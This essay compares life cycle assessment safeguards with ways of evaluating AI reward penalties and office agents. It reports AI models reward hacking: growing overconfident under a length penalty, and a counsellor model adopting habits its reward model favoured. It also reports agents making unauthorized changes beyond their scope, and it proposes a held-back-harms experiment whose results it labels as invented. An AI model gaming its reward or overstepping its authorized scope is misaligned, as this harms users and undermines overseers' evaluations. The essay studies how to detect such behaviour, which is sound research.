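In one experiment, a small model was trained with a penalty on answer length, whose strength λ was set to 0, 4 or 8, with four runs at each setting. The penalty shortened the answers as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly, although its score on a multiple-choice test did not change. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the shift.

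Lamparth and colleagues explain this as pressure moving from one flaw in the reward model to another. A shared resource, tokens, may also be involved, since caveats and explanations both use tokens and a penalty on tokens discourages both. Either way, improving a listed indicator worsened two unlisted ones.

They classify the possible results of such a correction as follows:

| | No other unwanted feature changes | Another unwanted feature changes |
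|---|---|---|
| True quality rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| True quality stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| True quality falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The right-hand column includes features that improve, so it is broader than burden shifting.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed set of stored answers can distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every stored answer. The trained model may produce kinds of answers that the set hardly contains, such as short and overconfident ones. LCA analysts face the same difficulty when they use correlations among existing products to predict designs that an optimizer has yet to produce. The remedy is to measure what the trained model does and to track several unwanted features at once. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed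 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to establish success.

### Penalties that helped

Penalties that cover only some harms do not always shift harm elsewhere. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to reply to patients as a counsellor, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. Every five training steps, a second language model read 32 replies, looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favour, and could add a penalty for one of them. It found 20 such habits in all.

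Baldo and colleagues then scored the counsellor on MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations that played no part in training. These are its average scores late in training:

| Quality of the conversation | Reward model alone | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy and competence | 3.54 | 3.73 |
| Ethical and professional conduct | 3.98 | 4.32 |
| Assessment and response | 3.37 | 3.72 |
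| Relationship with the patient | 3.51 | 3.79 |
| Communication problems specific to AI | 2.52 | 3.66 |

All five categories improved, so the penalties did not shift burden among them. This is good evidence against any claim that a partial list must cause harm. It fits the idea, from the theory of partial objectives, that a person can revise the list while the optimizer is running.

The list initially missed one habit, which was starting replies with "Okay". With the reward model alone, the share of replies that began this way grew from almost none to about 60 per cent. It grew in the same way with penalties until one of them covered the habit explicitly. The other penalties neither caused the habit nor stopped it, so it is a gap in coverage rather than a shifted burden. Designers need to tell the two apart, because a shifted burden leaves people worse off than they would be without the penalty,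 and a gap does not.

So the fourth premise holds in a modest form. Partial measures can shift harm, as a penalty did in at least one controlled experiment, but they can also bring co-benefits.

### Measures without a list

The strongest objection to the fourth premise is that measures based on attainable goals do not need a list of harms, so they can cover harms nobody thought of.

Krakovna, who developed two impact measures, said on AXRP that it was "probably not possible" to construct a useful one that is neutral about values. In an example she credits to Stuart Armstrong, an agent knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. People would mind only if the water was special in some way, and a measure can register that loss only if it represents the difference between that water and the pool's. Krakovna suggests that people's preferences could enter through how the measure describes the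 world, as well as through weights.

The description of the world therefore limits what the measure covers, much as a list does. But the description can distinguish far more things than a designer could write down, so the objection still has force. A general measure should leave fewer gaps than a list of penalties, but experiments are needed to find out whether it leaves few enough under strong optimization.

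### Disputed assessments

LCA results are often disputed, so LCA may seem a poor model to copy. Scrucca, Baldassarri and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in LCA*, gave six practitioners the same data on a bottle of Italian red wine, and their results differed noticeably. Brandão, Busch and Kendall (2023), in *Life cycle assessment, quo vadis?*, surveyed 124 practitioners. Over 90 per cent thought results for similar systems vary with the data and the methods. Sixty per cent disagreed that the ISO standards give good enough guidance, and over 70 per cent worried that companies could use conflicting results to make misleading green claims.

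The second stage of the wine study is the best reply. When the six practitioners adopted the same system boundaries and processes, their results became comparable in every category, although their choice of data sets still caused some variation. They could find the source of the disagreement because each had drawn a boundary the others could inspect. The safeguards help people trace a disagreement to its cause, which is useful even when they can't settle it.

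This works only if analysts publish enough detail. *All LCA models are wrong. Are some of them useful?* (2026) notes that analysts often publish results without the inventory or the models behind them. *Controversy and consensus* (2025) warns that in assessments of new technologies, even sound standards may create false confidence and turn debatable value choices into requirements. People could easily place the same false confidence in an agent that has passed a standard test for side effects.

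### Critical review

ISO 14044 defines critical review as a check that a study is consistent with the standards. Reviewers must confirm that the methods follow the standard and are scientifically valid, that the data suit the study's goal, that the interpretation reflects the study's limitations, and that the report is transparent and consistent. A panel that includes at least three experts must review any study that supports a public comparison of competing products. The panel may follow the study from the start or read it at the end. The published report must include the reviewers' comments and the analysts' answers.

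A competent review panel would surely have questioned the vehicle lifetimes assumed in a bad 2007 study by CNW Marketing Research. The study reported that many large sport utility vehicles use less energy per mile than a Toyota Prius, but it assumed that a Hummer H1 would last 35 years and 379,000 miles, and a Prius less than 12 years and 109,000 miles.

Direct evidence that review improves studies is thin. The textbook chapter *Critical review* states that it may help to identify mistakes and generally improve quality, which is a reasonable expectation but not a measurement. In *Comparison of type III environmental product declarations for construction products*, Gelowitz and McArthur (2017) examined 50 product data sheets that outside organizations had verified, and found that 38 per cent lacked information the ISO standard requires and 8 per cent contradicted themselves. The verifiers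 clearly missed a lot, but without a group of unverified data sheets we can't tell how many errors they prevented. Verifying a data sheet is also not the same as reviewing a full study.

The review process also has weaknesses. The organization that pays for a study, or the analyst who carries it out, usually chooses the reviewers. A separate document, BSI's *Environmental management life cycle assessment critical review processes and reviewer competencies*, sets detailed requirements for the process and for reviewers' skills. Its 2014 edition made it optional for reviewers to examine the inventory model or individual data sets, which is where the error in a figure like the cotton bag's 7,100 reuses would lie.

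### The safeguards applied to an office assistant

One task in *Task Success Is Not Enough* is to move a 22 April review meeting to 11 o'clock. The guests include external partners. Five safeguards from LCA would apply to this task as follows.

**A written scope.** Before the agent starts, someone lists the changes that the request authorizes. The evaluator can then find the unauthorized ones by subtraction:

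unauthorized changes = changes made − changes authorized

Here the scope covers the meeting's time but not new invitations to the partners. Choudhury and colleagues prove a related result for agents that share files. If reviewed changes and changes within an agent's scope are always harmless, any harm must come from an unreviewed change outside that scope.

Changes within the scope can still cause harm. An agent that moves the meeting without notifying anyone stays within its scope, but the partners may arrive at the wrong time, and the benchmark does not count this. An evaluation should therefore list the effects it leaves out and give a reason for each, as an LCA should for litter or noise. For this task, the list might include confusion among the guests, the user's time and anything that happens after the agent stops.

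*Task Success Is Not Enough* reports task completion and unauthorized changes separately, and distinguishes changes that outsiders can see from internal ones. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 completed almost the same share of tasks, 87.6 and 88.1 per cent, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorized changes in 23.9 per cent of runs, compared with 7.5 per cent for GPT-5.4. A success score alone would have hidden this difference. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that write and run code, uses the term "harmful success" for runs that complete the task but also do damage, and warns that the success may reassure users.

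An evaluator can score the same record of actions again under a different scope, for instance by counting invitations to the guests as part of moving a meeting. If the ranking of two agents changes, it depends on the choice of scope. *Task Success Is Not Enough* includes such checks with more permissive rules. Several teams could also score the same records independently, as the six practitioners did with the wine.

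Outside reviewers would need the full record of the agent's actions. They should see the scope before the test begins, while it can still change, and should choose some of the measurements themselves without telling the developer which ones. Someone other than the developer should appoint the reviewers, to avoid a known weakness of LCA.

These safeguards would detect only harms that someone measures. Neth makes the same point about optimizing several proxies instead of one, since they can still all miss a feature that nobody can measure.

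### A test with held-back harms

An experiment could test the fourth premise. Researchers would give software agents tasks in a simulated company and define twelve kinds of harm in advance, such as deleted files, slower services, higher costs and weaker access controls. Tests hidden from the agents would measure all twelve. Avoiding six of the harms, but not the other six, should require some limited resource that the task also needs.

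The researchers would then penalize three harms from each half and hold the other six back. They would repeat the experiment with several random splits, so that the result doesn't depend on which harms are easy to avoid. One further group of agents would have no penalties, and another would have penalties on all twelve harms, to show whether the agents can avoid the held-back harms at all.

A simple way to raise the optimization pressure is to let an agent attempt each task several times and keep the attempt with the highest score after penalties. Here are invented results, in harmful events per hundred tasks:

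| Attempts per task | Penalized harms: no penalty | Penalized harms: with penalty | Held-back harms: no penalty | Held-back harms: with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 8 | 24 | 9 | 24 | 26 |
| 64 | 30 | 3 | 30 | 42 |

With one attempt there is nothing to choose between, so the penalty has no effect. With 64 attempts, it prevents 27 harms of the kinds it covers and adds 12 of other kinds. The burden has shifted, but the total has fallen from 60 to 45, so the penalty is worth having if all the harms are equally serious.

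Researchers must compare agents that face the same pressure and complete about the same share of tasks, because an agent that does less usually causes less harm. They should also repeat the experiment with longer training, which may produce behaviour that choosing among attempts does not. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that true performance may start to decline while the training score is still rising, so researchers should measure throughout the run, not only at the end.

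Some harms will need a judge instead of a hidden test. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of three strong language models from different developers, counts only their unanimous verdicts and keeps the panel out of training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge every 20 steps. It looks for a widening gap, whatever its size, because a judge that is always too generous would produce a steady gap. The held-back harms must also stay secret, because once a developer uses them to choose between versions of an agent, they become part of what the developer optimizes.

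Before starting, the researchers should decide how large a rise in held-back harms would matter, say 10 per cent, and plan enough runs to detect it. If the penalties work but the rise stays below that threshold at every level of pressure and in nearly every split, that would be evidence against the fourth premise. A fall in held-back harms would be stronger evidence against it, because it would mean that partial penalties were bringing co-benefits. If held-back harms rose just as much when they shared no resource with the task, burdens would still be shifting, but the second premise's explanation for the shift would be wrong.

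A final group of agents could have a general penalty instead of the list, such as one for disagreement among overseers. If that penalty kept all twelve harms low even with 64 attempts, the objection that a good measure needs no list would be largely right, at least for these tasks.
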